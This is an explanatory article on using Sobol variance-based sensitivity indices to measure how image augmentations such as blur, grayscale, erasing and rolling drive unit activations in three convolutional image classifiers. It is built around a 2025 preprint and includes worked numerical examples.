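# Using Sobol sensitivity indices to attribute neuron activations in image classifiers to input augmentations

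## What the method measures and where it comes from

Sobol indices measure how much each input contributes to the variation in a system's output. They belong to sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a model's output depends on uncertainty in its inputs. Engineers and environmental scientists have long used them on computer models of physical systems. More recently, researchers have begun to use them on image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes such as "tree frog" or "television".

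An image classifier contains thousands of small computing units. Each unit produces numbers in response to a photograph, and those numbers change when someone turns the photograph grey, blurs it or removes a piece. Sobol indices split the variance of such a number into shares due to each alteration alone and shares due to alterations acting in combination. The main example is a preprint that Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets posted in March 2025 and revised in January 2026. They measured these shares throughout three well-known classifiers.

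### Units, feature maps and checkpoints

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. The three classifiers take a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, and pass it through a series of layers. Most of the layers are convolutional. A convolutional unit has a small grid of weights, for example three by three, for each channel of its input. In the first layer, the channels are red, green and blue. To compute one value, the unit multiplies each weight by the number at the matching position in a patch of the image, then adds up the products and a constant. A further step usually sets negative results to zero. The final value is the unit's activation at that location. The unit repeats this calculation with the same weights for other patches across the image.

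Suppose the weights are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. Over a patch of even sky, the products cancel and the activation is zero. The activation is large where a dark tree trunk on the left meets bright sky on the right. This unit therefore detects vertical edges that go from dark to bright, left to right. The grid of all its activations for one image, called its feature map, shows roughly where those edges lie. In a real classifier, an optimisation procedure sets the weights during training. Each layer after the first takes the previous layer's feature maps as input, so a unit far from the input can respond to a texture or a part of an object spread over a large area of the photograph.

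The last layer is fully connected, as are the last few in some networks. Each unit in a fully connected layer takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer, so it has a single activation per image rather than a map. The final layer has one unit per class, and the classifier outputs the class whose unit has the highest activation. A "unit" here means either one output channel of a convolutional layer or one output of a fully connected layer. Kharyuk and colleagues call it a neuron.

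A checkpoint is a point in the network where the researcher records activations. The preprint uses eight in AlexNet, its smallest network by this count. The first checkpoint has 64 units, each with a 27 by 27 feature map, which makes 46,656 activations per image. The last has 1,000 activations, one for each class. The eight checkpoints total 205,672 activations per image, compared with 553,448 for ResNet18 and 1,539,560 for VGG11. Each activation has its own variance, so the indices of a convolutional unit also form a map, with a value at every location.

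Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, so the same image always produces the same activation. For a given photograph, unit and location, the activation depends only on how the photograph was altered beforehand. If x₁ is the strength of a blur and x₂ is the distance of a sideways shift, the activation is a function y = f(x₁, x₂). Nobody could write f in a readable form, but a Sobol analysis only requires evaluating it, which anyone with the network can do as often as they like. In the preprint, the photograph also changes from run to run, so its class becomes another input to the function.

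### What the augmentations do to a photograph

An augmentation is a deliberate alteration of an input image. The name comes from training, where developers enlarge a set of photographs by adding altered copies. The input might be a photograph of a green tree frog on a brown branch, with a red flower near the left edge.

Grayscale replaces the three colour numbers of each pixel with a single brightness. The frog, branch and flower keep their outlines and shading, but if the frog's green and the flower's red were equally bright, both become the same grey.

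Gaussian blur has nearly the opposite effect. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights fall with distance along a bell curve, and a wider curve blurs the image more. The frog stays green and the flower stays red, but the pattern on the frog's skin and the edges of its toes fade.

Erasing blanks out a rectangle of random size, shape and position, and leaves the pixels outside it unchanged. In a photo of a frog, the rectangle may cover the head or only background. The change in a neuron's activation therefore depends a good deal on where the rectangle falls.

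Rolling shifts the whole image and brings the pixels pushed off one edge back in at the opposite edge. Rolling the photograph 40 pixels to the left moves the flower off the left edge and back in on the right, with a visible seam where the old edges meet. The pixels change position but keep their values. Most of a convolutional unit's feature map shifts with the image, but the activation at any fixed location can still change a great deal because different content now lies there.

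The preprint groups these four with a fixed sharpening step and has a second set of seven augmentations. Four of the seven change colour and light. Brightness makes the photograph lighter or darker, and contrast widens or narrows the gap between its light and dark parts. Saturation makes the colours more vivid or paler, with grayscale as the lower limit. Hue moves all the colours round the colour wheel together, so the green frog may turn blue. The other three are a horizontal flip (mirror image), a rotation of up to ten degrees followed by cropping, and a blur confined to an ellipse near the centre.

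### Dividing variance among causes

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. Variance can be divided among causes. In a greenhouse, for example, watering might account for 60 per cent of the variance in plant height and light for 30 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent might arise because extra light helps only the plants that have enough water. This last share is an interaction, an effect that two causes have jointly and that neither has by itself.

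A simpler way to study a unit is to apply one alteration at a time to the original photograph and record how far the activation moves. This takes little computation and the results are easy to read, but it can miss an effect entirely. For example, a hypothetical unit might have an activation of 10 for the frog as long as the photograph retains either its colour or its fine texture, and 0 when both are gone. Grayscale alone leaves the activation at 10, and so does a strong blur alone. Someone who tries them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects the unit.

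If blur and grayscale are each applied on the toss of a coin, there are four equally likely cases. The activation is 0 when both are applied and 10 otherwise, giving a mean of 7.5 and a variance of 18.75. Averaged over the blurred and unblurred cases, the activation is 10 in colour and 5 in grey. This difference accounts for a variance of 6.25, a third of the total. By the same calculation, blur accounts for another third, and the rest comes from the interaction between the two. The one-at-a-time test went wrong because it always started from the intact photograph. Applying grayscale to a blurred photograph would have reduced the activation from 10 to 0. Varying both alterations together covers both starting points.

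Changing one part of an image at a time can miss the combined effect of changing several parts. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) give the example of a face, where covering one eye or the mouth may barely lower a classifier's score, while covering both may lower it substantially. The same problem arises in operations research, the study of how best to allocate tasks and resources, where analysts mostly vary one factor at a time. Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024) point out in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* that this can overlook factors that change the best solution only when they change jointly.

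### From Hoeffding's decomposition to image classifiers

*Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (Owen, 2012) traces this way of splitting variance to Fisher and Mackenzie's 1923 analysis of variance, which dealt with experiments in which each factor takes one of a finite number of levels. Wassily Hoeffding generalised it in 1948 to functions of continuous variables. If the inputs vary independently, such a function splits into a constant, a part for each input alone, a part for each pair of inputs, and so on up to a part that involves them all. The parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the whole function. Hoeffding was studying how a class of statistics behaves in large samples, not computer models. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Hoeffding decomposition* traces that name to his 1948 paper.

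The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol (1926–2025), who specialized in calculation by random sampling, reached the same decomposition in 1969 by a different method. According to Owen, Hoeffding took a function apart, whereas Sobol built one from simple standard pieces and then grouped the pieces that involve the same inputs. Sobol introduced the indices named after him in a 1990 Russian paper, which appeared in English in 1993.

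According to Owen, Sobol indices are convenient because one can estimate them without first working out any of the parts of the decomposition. This only requires running the model on pairs of inputs that share some values and differ in the rest. If the two outputs in a pair tend to agree, the shared inputs must account for much of the variance. The method therefore suits systems whose inner workings are too complicated to write out.

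*Ilya M. Sobol’ (1926–2025)*, a tribute by Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026), describes the question behind Sobol’s work as how much of the uncertainty in a model's output each uncertain input causes. For example, a hydrologist who models a river's peak flow from uncertain data on rainfall, soil and vegetation may want to know which of them is most worth measuring better. The indices became a standard tool in the earth and environmental sciences and in engineering because of questions like this, but they have not replaced simpler methods. Tarantola and colleagues surveyed 16,513 publications on sensitivity analysis from before 2023 and found that only about a fifth used global methods, which vary all the inputs together over wide ranges. They attributed the slow uptake partly to the complexity of these methods and partly to a reluctance to leave familiar ones.

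Applying Sobol indices to image classifiers instead of river models requires little new mathematics, since a trained network is also a function that one can run at will. In 2021, Fel and colleagues covered regions of a photograph with random masks of varying strength and used Sobol indices to find which regions mattered to the classifier's final score. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets instead used kinds of alteration, such as blur or rolling, as the inputs to the analysis, and the activations of units throughout the network, including the final layer, as the outputs.

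The experimenter chooses how strongly to blur a photograph, whereas the range of rainfall in a hydrological model reflects real uncertainty about the world. A wider range of blur would generally give blur a larger share of the variance. The shares therefore describe a unit under the chosen ranges of augmentation, and comparisons between augmentations depend on how severe the experimenter made each one.

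### The preprint's aim and its three networks

The preprint's motivation comes from neuroscience. In a treatment and control experiment, a researcher compares the activity of neurons with and without a stimulus, and attributes the difference to the stimulus. Such experiments on the visual system have found specialised cells and regions. Some neurons in the inferior temporal cortex respond to faces or hands, blood flow to area V4 increases when people view coloured abstract figures, and area V5, also called MT, responds to moving patterns. Kharyuk and colleagues wanted to know whether the units of an artificial network specialise similarly, with some especially sensitive to changes in colour, for example, and others to changes in position.

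Neuroscientists typically vary one kind of stimulus at a time, but a working brain has to handle many at once, so the preprint applies several alterations to each image. Its Sobol analysis puts every photograph through a random mixture of alterations and compares results across the mixtures, with no separate untreated group. A unit counts as specialised if changes in some property of the image account for a notable share of the variance in its activation. The preprint ends with the hope that the same framework could be used to study biological networks in complex surroundings. That remains an assumption, since the study contains no recordings from living neurons.

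The photographs come from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Kharyuk and colleagues used the 1,000-class version made for its annual recognition contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC). From each class, they took 732 training photographs, the number available in the smallest class, and all 50 validation photographs.

All three networks are part of that contest's history. AlexNet (2012) has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. VGG11 (2014) has eight convolutional layers with small grids of weights, also followed by three fully connected layers. ResNet18 (2015) is deeper and has skip connections, which let a signal bypass a block of layers by adding the block's input to its output. The preprint reports that AlexNet's first answer is correct for 56 per cent of unaltered validation photographs, VGG11's for 69 per cent and ResNet18's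 for 70 per cent.

These networks are old and small. Their size makes them practical for a method that has to run a network a very large number of times. The findings may not extend to many later image classifiers, which are based on the transformer, a design without convolutional layers of this kind. Because the input variables describe the image rather than the network's structure, Kharyuk and colleagues expect that others can reuse the framework on networks built for other tasks. New measurements would be needed to determine whether units in a newer design show similar patterns.

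## First-order, second-order and total indices for one unit

A Sobol analysis splits a unit's activation into parts and measures the variance of each part. Its input variables are the random quantities that the experimenter varies from run to run. With only two, the whole calculation is short enough to do by hand. In this invented example, the two variables are grayscale and blur, each on or off with probability one half, independently of the other. The unit's activation at one location is 10 for the unaltered photograph, 6 with grayscale only, 8 with blur only and 6 with both.

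The four cases are equally likely, so the mean activation is 7.5. The squared distances from the mean are 6.25, 2.25, 0.25 and 2.25. The variance is their average, 2.75.

### Splitting the activation into parts

The first part is the mean, 7.5, which is the best guess for someone who knows nothing about the alterations. The activation averages 9 over the two colour cases and 6 over the two grey cases, so learning whether the image is grey changes the guess by the grayscale part, which is +1.5 for colour and −1.5 for grey. Similarly, the activation averages 8 without blur and 7 with it, so the blur part is +0.5 or −0.5.

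For the unaltered photograph, these parts add up to 7.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 9.5, but the activation is 10. The remaining 0.5 is the interaction part, which depends on both variables together.

| Grayscale | Blur | Constant | Grayscale part | Blur part | Interaction part | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 7.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 10 |
| on | off | 7.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 6 |
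| off | on | 7.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 8 |
| on | on | 7.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 6 |

The same procedure works for any number d of independent variables x₁, x₂, and so on, provided that the activation has a finite variance. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, write the activation y of a single unit as

y = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

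The first sum runs over single variables and the second over pairs. Further sums cover triples and larger sets, up to one part that involves all d variables. The parts are

f₀ = E(y)

fᵢ(xᵢ) = E(y | xᵢ) − f₀

fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E(y | xᵢ, xⱼ) − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ) − f₀

Here E(y) is the mean of y, and E(y | xᵢ) is its mean when xᵢ is fixed and all the other variables vary. The part for a larger set of variables is the mean of y with those variables fixed, minus the parts for its smaller subsets. The final part is the remainder, so the parts add up exactly to the activation for any network.

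### Why the parts are uncorrelated

Every part except the constant averages to zero over any one of its own variables, whatever values the others have, because the subtractions remove any average effect that a smaller part already contains. In the table, for example, the interaction part is +0.5 and −0.5 in the two colour cases, and −0.5 and +0.5 in the two grey ones.

Any two different parts are uncorrelated. At least one variable appears in one part and not in the other, and the proof in *On the separability of multivariate functions* (2013) averages the product of the two parts over that variable first. The part without the variable stays constant while the other averages to zero, so the product averages to zero. Since both parts have a mean of zero, the average of their product is their covariance, which is therefore zero. In the example, the products of the grayscale part and the interaction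 part are 0.75, 0.75, −0.75 and −0.75, which average to zero.

Squaring the deviation of y from its mean produces the square of each part plus cross-products between parts. The cross-products average to zero, which leaves

V(y) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + …

where V(y) is the variance of the activation, Vᵢ is the variance of fᵢ, and Vᵢⱼ is the variance of fᵢⱼ. In the example, the grayscale part has variance 2.25, and the blur and interaction parts have 0.25 each. They add up to 2.75.

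The argument assumes that the variables are independent. If the experimenter always switched grayscale and blur on together, the activation would be either 10 or 6, and either variable alone would predict it. Each would explain all the variance, and the two shares would add up to 2. No analysis of those runs could separate the two effects. According to *Sensitivity analysis using Sobol' indices*, part of the documentation for OpenTURNS, a software library for studying uncertainty, one can still define the indices for dependent inputs, but they lose some of their properties.

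### Defining the three indices

The first-order index of a variable is the share of the variance that it explains on its own:

Sᵢ = Vᵢ / V(y) = V(E(y | xᵢ)) / V(y)

For a variable with many possible values, such as the width of a blur, *sensobol* (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2021) describes how to picture the numerator by plotting the output against the variable, cutting the plot into narrow vertical bins and taking the mean output in each bin. The variance of these means approximates Vᵢ. If the means are all about equal, the variable has almost no effect on its own.

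The second-order index is the share due to the interaction of two variables, beyond their separate effects:

Sᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ / V(y) = [V(E(y | xᵢ, xⱼ)) − Vᵢ − Vⱼ] / V(y)

The total index of a variable adds up its first-order index and every interaction in which it takes part. With three variables, T₁ = S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃. An equivalent formula is

Tᵢ = E(V(y | all variables except xᵢ)) / V(y)

To apply this formula, we fix all the other variables, vary only xᵢ and record the variance of the output. We then average that variance over all settings of the other variables and divide by V(y) to get the total index. In the example, the activation without blur is 10 or 6 depending on grayscale, a variance of 4. With blur it is 8 or 6, a variance of 1. The average is 2.5, so the total index for grayscale is 2.5 / 2.75 = 0.909.

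| Variable | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | 2.25 / 2.75 = 0.818 | 2.50 / 2.75 = 0.909 |
| Blur | 0.25 / 2.75 = 0.091 | 0.50 / 2.75 = 0.182 |

The second-order index of the pair is 0.25 / 2.75 = 0.091. Grayscale therefore accounts for most of the variance by itself. Blur has a much smaller effect, and half of its total index comes from the interaction. The two interact because blur lowers the activation from 10 to 8 in a colour image but leaves it at 6 in a grey one.

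### Choosing an index for a purpose

To find units that respond to the loss of colour, an experimenter would rank them by their first-order index for grayscale, a use Puy and colleagues call "factor prioritization". The index is the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if the experimenter held grayscale fixed. The variance due to blur is then 1 in colour and 0 in grey, an average of 0.5, which is 82 per cent below the original 2.75.

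The total index is the right one for deciding which variables to ignore, a task called "factor fixing". If its true value is zero, the variable has no effect, alone or in combination. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) explains that a variable with a low total index is unimportant and can be frozen at a default value. A low first-order index is not enough to justify freezing a variable.

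Suppose a second unit has an activation of 5 when exactly one of the two augmentations is on, and 1 otherwise. Its activation averages 3 whether the image is in colour or grey, and whether or not it is blurred, so both first-order indices are 0. The variance is 4 and comes entirely from the interaction, so the second-order index and both total indices are 1. Discarding variables with low first-order indices would remove both of the variables that control this unit.

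Kharyuk and colleagues may have found a real case like this one. In their preprint, they treat the order of the augmentations as an input variable. In all three networks, they found that the order had low first-order indices but high total indices, and concluded that it acts through interactions. This could happen because blurring an image after erasing a rectangle softens the rectangle's edges, whereas blurring it beforehand leaves them sharp. How much the order matters then depends on the size of the rectangle and the strength of the blur.

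Second-order indices can identify which pairs of variables interact. A high total index does not give this information, but there are many pairs to check. Puy and colleagues point out that a model with 10 variables has 45 pairs and 1,023 variance terms in all. They credit Homma and Saltelli (1996) with proposing the total index as a way around this problem, since it needs only one number per variable. If a variable's total and first-order indices are nearly equal, it interacts little with the others.

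### Why total indices can add up to more than one

The first-order indices and all the interaction indices add up to 1. The total indices can add up to more than 1, because each includes every interaction that involves its variable. The sum therefore counts an interaction between two variables twice and one between three variables three times. In the first example, the total indices add up to 0.909 + 0.182 = 1.091, and the excess of 0.091 is the second-order index. For the unit that responds when exactly one augmentation is applied, they add up to 2.

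Owen gives the general rule that the sum of the total indices equals the sum of all the variance shares, each multiplied by the number of variables it involves. This sum is called the mean dimension. If it is one, the variables never interact, and the activation is a sum of their separate effects. The first unit has a mean dimension of 1.091, so its variables interact little.

Total indices are unsuitable for a pie chart because they can count the same variance more than once. If blur has a total index of 0.6 and grayscale has 0.5, the two sum to more than 1 because some of the variance is included in both. Shapley effects avoid this double counting by dividing each interaction among the variables involved. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) makes a similar distinction for explanations of a model's predictions. An input's "pure"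 effect excludes interactions, its "full" effect includes them whole, and its "partial" effect includes an equal share of each.

### What the indices leave out

Variance is an average of squares, so the indices don't show the direction of an effect. A high index for grayscale could mean that removing colour lowers the activation, raises it, or lowers it in some images and raises it in others. *Global sensitivity analysis of a single-cell HBV model for viral dynamics*, a study of hepatitis B infection in the liver, contrasts Sobol indices with partial rank correlation, which does indicate whether an input's influence is positive or negative.

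The indices also don't describe the form of an interaction. Reversing every sign in the interaction column of the table above would give activations of 9 for the unaltered photograph, 7 with grayscale only, 9 with blur only and 5 with both. The variance would still be 2.75 and all the indices would stay the same, but blur would have no effect on a colour image and would lower the activation from 7 to 5 in a grey one, the opposite of the original pattern. Telling the two units apart requires the average activation for each combination of settings.

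The indices also don't measure how much a unit's activation varies in absolute terms. Multiplying every activation in the example by 100 multiplies each variance by 10,000 and leaves the shares unchanged. A unit whose activation barely changes can therefore have the same indices as one whose activation varies widely. In the three networks, Kharyuk and colleagues saw no connection between the units most sensitive to a single augmentation and those with high variance. The variance is worth reporting alongside the indices, so that readers can easily spot a large share of a negligible variance.

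If the activation never changes, the variance is zero and the shares are undefined. SALib, the Python package that the preprint used for sampling, then divides zero by zero when it rescales the activations, and returns "not a number" instead of zero for the index. A unit that was inactive throughout therefore has no usable indices and has to be left out of any average or ranking.

Even when the variance is large, a few runs may account for most of it. Puy and colleagues caution that variance may be a poor measure of uncertainty when the output is highly skewed or has several peaks. Skewed outputs are likely in these networks, because many units set negative results to zero. If a unit outputs 0 in 99 runs and 10 in one, that one run contributes 99 per cent of the variance, so the indices mostly describe what set it apart.

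### Closed indices and pure interactions

Published definitions of the index of a pair do not all refer to the same quantity. Some authors mean the pure interaction, which is the second-order index defined above. Others mean the closed index, the share that the two variables explain together, with their separate effects included:

closed index of xᵢ and xⱼ = V(E(y | xᵢ, xⱼ)) / V(y) = Sᵢ + Sⱼ + Sᵢⱼ

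In the first example, the pure interaction between grayscale and blur is 0.091. Their closed index is 1.0 because together they determine the activation completely. Reading 1.0 as the interaction would overstate it by a factor of about 11. For a single variable, the closed index equals the first-order index.

A plain S can denote either the closed index of a set or its pure interaction, depending on the source. Equation 5 of the preprint uses it for the closed index, as do Damblin and Ghione (2021) in *Adaptive use of replicated Latin Hypercube Designs for computing Sobol' sensitivity indices*, who underline the S for a pure interaction. OpenTURNS uses a plain S for the pure interaction and adds "cl" for the closed index. In Puy and colleagues' paper, the formula for a pair subtracts the two first-order effects, but the accompanying text describes the result as including them.

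SALib's code also subtracts the first-order indices, so its second-order output is the pure interaction. Comparing that output with the preprint's equation 5 requires adding the two first-order indices back. A closed index can never be smaller than the first-order index of either variable, which gives a check when it is unclear which kind of index a published value is. In the example, 0.091 is well below grayscale's 0.818, so it cannot be a closed index. With real estimates, the gap has to be larger than the estimation error to rule out a closed index.

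Closed indices also give the pure interactions for larger sets of variables. For three variables, Owen's formula subtracts the closed indices of the three pairs from the closed index of all three, then adds back the three first-order indices, because each variable's own effect appears in two of the pairs and has been subtracted twice.

Closed indices are useful when several random numbers describe a single cause. Erasing, for instance, has parameters for the size, shape and position of the rectangle. Suppose the rectangle always covers one quarter of the image, and separate coin tosses place it at the left or right and at the top or bottom. A unit gives 0 when the top left quarter is missing and 4 otherwise. The horizontal position, the vertical position and their interaction each account for a third of the variance. Few readers would need that split, and the closed index of the two positions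 together is 1, which means that erasing explains all the variance.

The preprint groups each augmentation's parameters into one variable. Its first-order index for erasing is therefore the closed index of all the erasing parameters, including any interactions among them. A group's total index also includes every interaction between its members and variables outside it. With three variables, the total index for the first two is the sum of all the indices except S₃. OpenTURNS's general formula gives the same result, but its worked example for this case leaves out S₁₃ and S₂₃.

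## Turning augmentations into random input variables

A Sobol analysis can attribute variance only to quantities that the experimenter varies, so the design starts with a list of those quantities and a probability distribution for each. Kharyuk and colleagues analyzed their two sets of augmentations separately. Each analysis has one input variable per augmentation, plus three others: the order of the augmentations, the class of the photograph, and whether the photograph comes from the training or validation data. The first analysis has eight variables and the second has ten.

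### Parameters and ranges

The first set has these random parameters:

| Augmentation | Random parameter | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing | Area of the rectangle, as a share of the image | 0.02 to 0.33 |
| Erasing | Ratio of the rectangle's sides | 0.3 to 3.3 |
| Erasing | Centre, horizontal and vertical | At least a fifth of the width or height from each edge |
| Rolling | Horizontal and vertical shift | Up to a fifth of the width or height, either way |
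| Gaussian blur | Width of the bell curve, σ, in pixels | 0.1 to 2 |
| Grayscale | Applied or not | On or off |
| Sharpening | Applied or not, at a fixed factor of 1.5 | On or off |

Kharyuk and colleagues drew every numerical parameter uniformly from its range, except the ratio of a rectangle's sides. They drew the logarithm of that ratio uniformly, so that tall and wide rectangles come up about equally often. Drawing the ratio itself uniformly from 0.3 to 3.3 would give a value above 1 in 77 per cent of cases.

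Some of the nominal ranges overstate how much the image changes. In an image 224 pixels wide, a square that covers a third of the area is about 129 pixels across. If its centre lies 45 pixels from an edge, about 20 pixels of its width fall outside the image. The blur averages over a window of only seven by seven pixels, which cuts off the tails of a wide bell curve. At σ = 2, the truncated curve blurs the image about as much as a full curve with σ = 1.6. At the low end of the range, σ = 0.1 leaves the image practically unchanged.

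In the second set, brightness is scaled by a factor between 0.1 and 2.5, and contrast and saturation by factors between 0.01 and 3.5, where 1 means no change. Hue shifts by up to half a turn round the colour wheel in either direction, so any hue can become any other. Rotation goes up to ten degrees either way, and the horizontal flip is on or off. The local blur has a fixed strength of σ = 2 inside an ellipse of random size, tilt and position. The ellipse covers less than 3 per cent of the image on average, so the blur alters the image much less than erasing does.

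Saturation is drawn from 0.01 to 3.5, so about 72 per cent of draws are above 1 and make the colours more vivid, and few come close to removing them. A unit that responds strongly to the complete loss of colour could therefore have a high index for grayscale and a much lower one for saturation.

### Grouping parameters into one variable

Erasing needs four random numbers, rolling needs two and the local blur needs five. If every number counted as a separate input, the first set would have 12 inputs and the second 14. Many of the resulting indices would be hard to interpret, such as the index for the interaction between the height of a rectangle's centre and the length of a sideways shift.

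Grouping the parameters by augmentation, as the preprint does, avoids this. The experimenter still draws each number from its own distribution. In SALib, the user gives each parameter a group name, and the program reports the indices by group. SALib's *Advanced Examples* uses a test function with three parameters and groups the second and third. The first-order indices are 0.317 for the first parameter and 0.456 for the group, and the interaction between them is 0.239. These add up to 1.01 instead of 1 because they are estimates.

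Grouping also reduces the number of times the network has to run, but an index for erasing doesn't show whether the size of the rectangle or its position matters more. A smaller analysis with the erasing parameters as separate inputs can show this.

### How the ranges decide the shares

Suppose a unit's activation is y = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs vary uniformly over a range of width 1. The variance of a uniform input is the square of its range divided by 12, so each input contributes 1/12 and has a first-order index of 0.5. If the range of x₁ is doubled, its contribution rises to 4/12, and the indices become 0.8 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂, although the unit hasn't changed.

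If a unit is nonlinear, the choice of range can also hide an effect completely. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 until σ reaches 1.5, and 0 beyond that. If σ is drawn from 0.1 to 1.5, blur has an index of zero. If the range extends to 2, about a quarter of the runs exceed the threshold, and blur accounts for a good deal of the variance.

Extreme values at the end of a range can also create interactions. In *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*, Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier that checks the emblems on cars in BMW's factories. They took 100 photographs under real lighting from 0 to 7,000 lux, with the emblem at any angle. The interaction between brightness and rotation had the largest index, 0.403, compared with 0.368 for rotation alone and 0.229 for brightness alone. This interaction may partly come from the darkest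 photographs, since the emblem's angle can't matter when the camera barely records it. The indices are approximate because Bahr and colleagues calculated them from a fitted polynomial with a relative error of 0.23.

An augmentation's Sobol index depends on the shape of its distribution as well as its width. Suppose that turning a photograph grey lowers an activation by 4, that raising the blur's σ from its lowest to its highest value lowers it linearly by the same amount, and that the two effects do not interact. If grayscale is on in half of the runs, it contributes a variance of 4. Blur contributes only 1.33, because most of its draws lie between the two extremes of σ. Grayscale then has an index of 0.75 and blur 0.25, even though their largest possible effects are equal.

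The grayscale and blur indices also measure different things. Grayscale is either on or off, so its index measures the effect of removing colour. Blur is on in every run, so its index measures only the effect of changing the blur's strength. Erasing likewise always removes at least 2 per cent of the image. If a unit's activation fell from 10 to 7 whenever a rectangle was missing, whatever its size, shape and position, the erasing index would be zero, because no run would include the intact image for comparison.

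Analysts of physical systems have a related problem. Hart and Gremaud (2018) point out in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* that users typically have to choose the input distributions from limited data or knowledge, and that the indices are useful only if they are robust to that choice. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) cites earlier work in which changing the distributions changed the ranking of the inputs.

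Hart and Gremaud offer a check that reweights the existing model runs, as if some input values had been more common and others rarer, and recalculates the indices without new runs. In an image study, this could show whether blur would still rank above rolling if weak blurs were more common than strong ones. The check can't extend an input's range, because no runs exist beyond the original limits, so it helps to sample from a wide range at the start. A sensible distribution might cover that range but put most of its probability near the unaltered image.

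### Using accuracy to compare strengths

Shift, rotation and blur have no common unit, but one way to compare them is to apply each augmentation by itself and measure how much the classifier's accuracy falls. *Affinity and Diversity* (2020) uses this change in accuracy, which it calls affinity, to measure how far augmented images depart from the network's training data. An affinity of zero means no departure, and a negative value means that the augmented images fall outside the range of the training data.

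Kharyuk and colleagues measured accuracy on the validation photographs for each augmentation. For augmentations with parameters, they drew three sets of parameters per photograph. The table gives the fraction of photographs for which the network's top prediction was correct.

| Augmentation | AlexNet | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 0.689 | 0.697 |
| **First set** | | | |
| Erasing | 0.397 | 0.587 | 0.571 |
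| Sharpening | 0.559 | 0.686 | 0.694 |
| Rolling | 0.504 | 0.652 | 0.659 |
| Grayscale | 0.340 | 0.550 | 0.559 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.451 | 0.580 | 0.619 |
| **Second set** | | | |
| Brightness | 0.496 | 0.625 | 0.640 |
| Contrast | 0.463 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| Saturation | 0.470 | 0.632 | 0.654 |
| Hue | 0.339 | 0.516 | 0.553 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.562 | 0.688 | 0.696 |
| Rotation | 0.491 | 0.603 | 0.626 |
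| Local blur | 0.550 | 0.677 | 0.684 |

The augmentations differ widely in severity. AlexNet loses 40 per cent of its correct answers under grayscale and 11 per cent under rolling, so a higher index for grayscale than for rolling partly results from the design. Severity also depends on the network. VGG11 and ResNet18 lose only about 20 per cent of their correct answers under grayscale. Erasing is more severe than blur for AlexNet and ResNet18, but slightly less severe for VGG11.

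An experimenter could instead set the ranges so that the losses are similar. Tětková and Hansen did this in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, a study of methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They chose each range so that the network's probability for the correct class fell by at least 10 per cent, on average, at one end of the range. This would make a comparison between blur and rolling fairer. It wouldn't work for grayscale, which has no strength to adjust, but a saturation factor between 0 and 1 could replace grayscale.

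Augmentations that reduce accuracy equally can still affect a unit inside the network differently. The horizontal flip hardly changes the accuracy of any of the three networks, but it moves content from the left of a photograph to the right. In an early layer, the activation at a fixed location near the left edge can therefore change completely while the predicted class stays the same.

### The order of the augmentations

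The order of two augmentations can change the resulting image. If the experimenter erases an upright rectangle and then rotates the photograph, the blank area is tilted. If the rotation comes first, the blank area stays upright and may cover different content. Similarly, rolling an image after erasing moves the blank area too, whereas erasing last leaves it where it was drawn.

Kharyuk and colleagues made the order of the augmentations a random variable, with every order equally likely. A fixed order would be simpler, but the indices would then describe only that order. Five augmentations have 120 possible orders, and seven have 5,040. The order is drawn independently of all the other inputs, so the variance can still be split into separate terms for each input and each interaction between inputs.

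Some orders produce the same image. Grayscale and rolling give the same result whichever comes first, and they are next to each other in 48 of the 120 orders. These 48 form 24 pairs with identical results, so there are at most 96 distinct results. Kharyuk and colleagues note that such cases allow a shorter list of orders. The entries in a shorter list need unequal probabilities to leave the analysis unchanged, because some stand for more than one of the original orders.

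SALib draws every input as a decimal number, which must then be converted if the input is an order or a class. Hera, a Python package with tools for SALib, rounds the number or uses it to look up an entry in a list. If the draws run from 0 to 4 and are rounded to the nearest whole number, 0 and 4 come up only half as often as 1, 2 and 3. Drawing from 0 to 5 and rounding down gives all five numbers the same chance. It doesn't matter which order gets which number, since the true indices depend only on the activations for each order.

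### Many photographs or one

A unit's activation depends heavily on what the photograph shows. Kharyuk and colleagues therefore included the class as a single input variable with 1,000 possible values. A separate variable for each class would have given more detail, but they considered so many inputs impractical.

The partition variable selects the training or the validation photographs with equal probability, so it can show whether a unit behaves differently on photographs used to train the network. Each class has 732 training photographs and 50 validation photographs, so each validation photograph is drawn about 15 times as often as each training photograph. The choice of photograph within a class also affects the activation and can raise the total indices, although it is not one of the listed variables.

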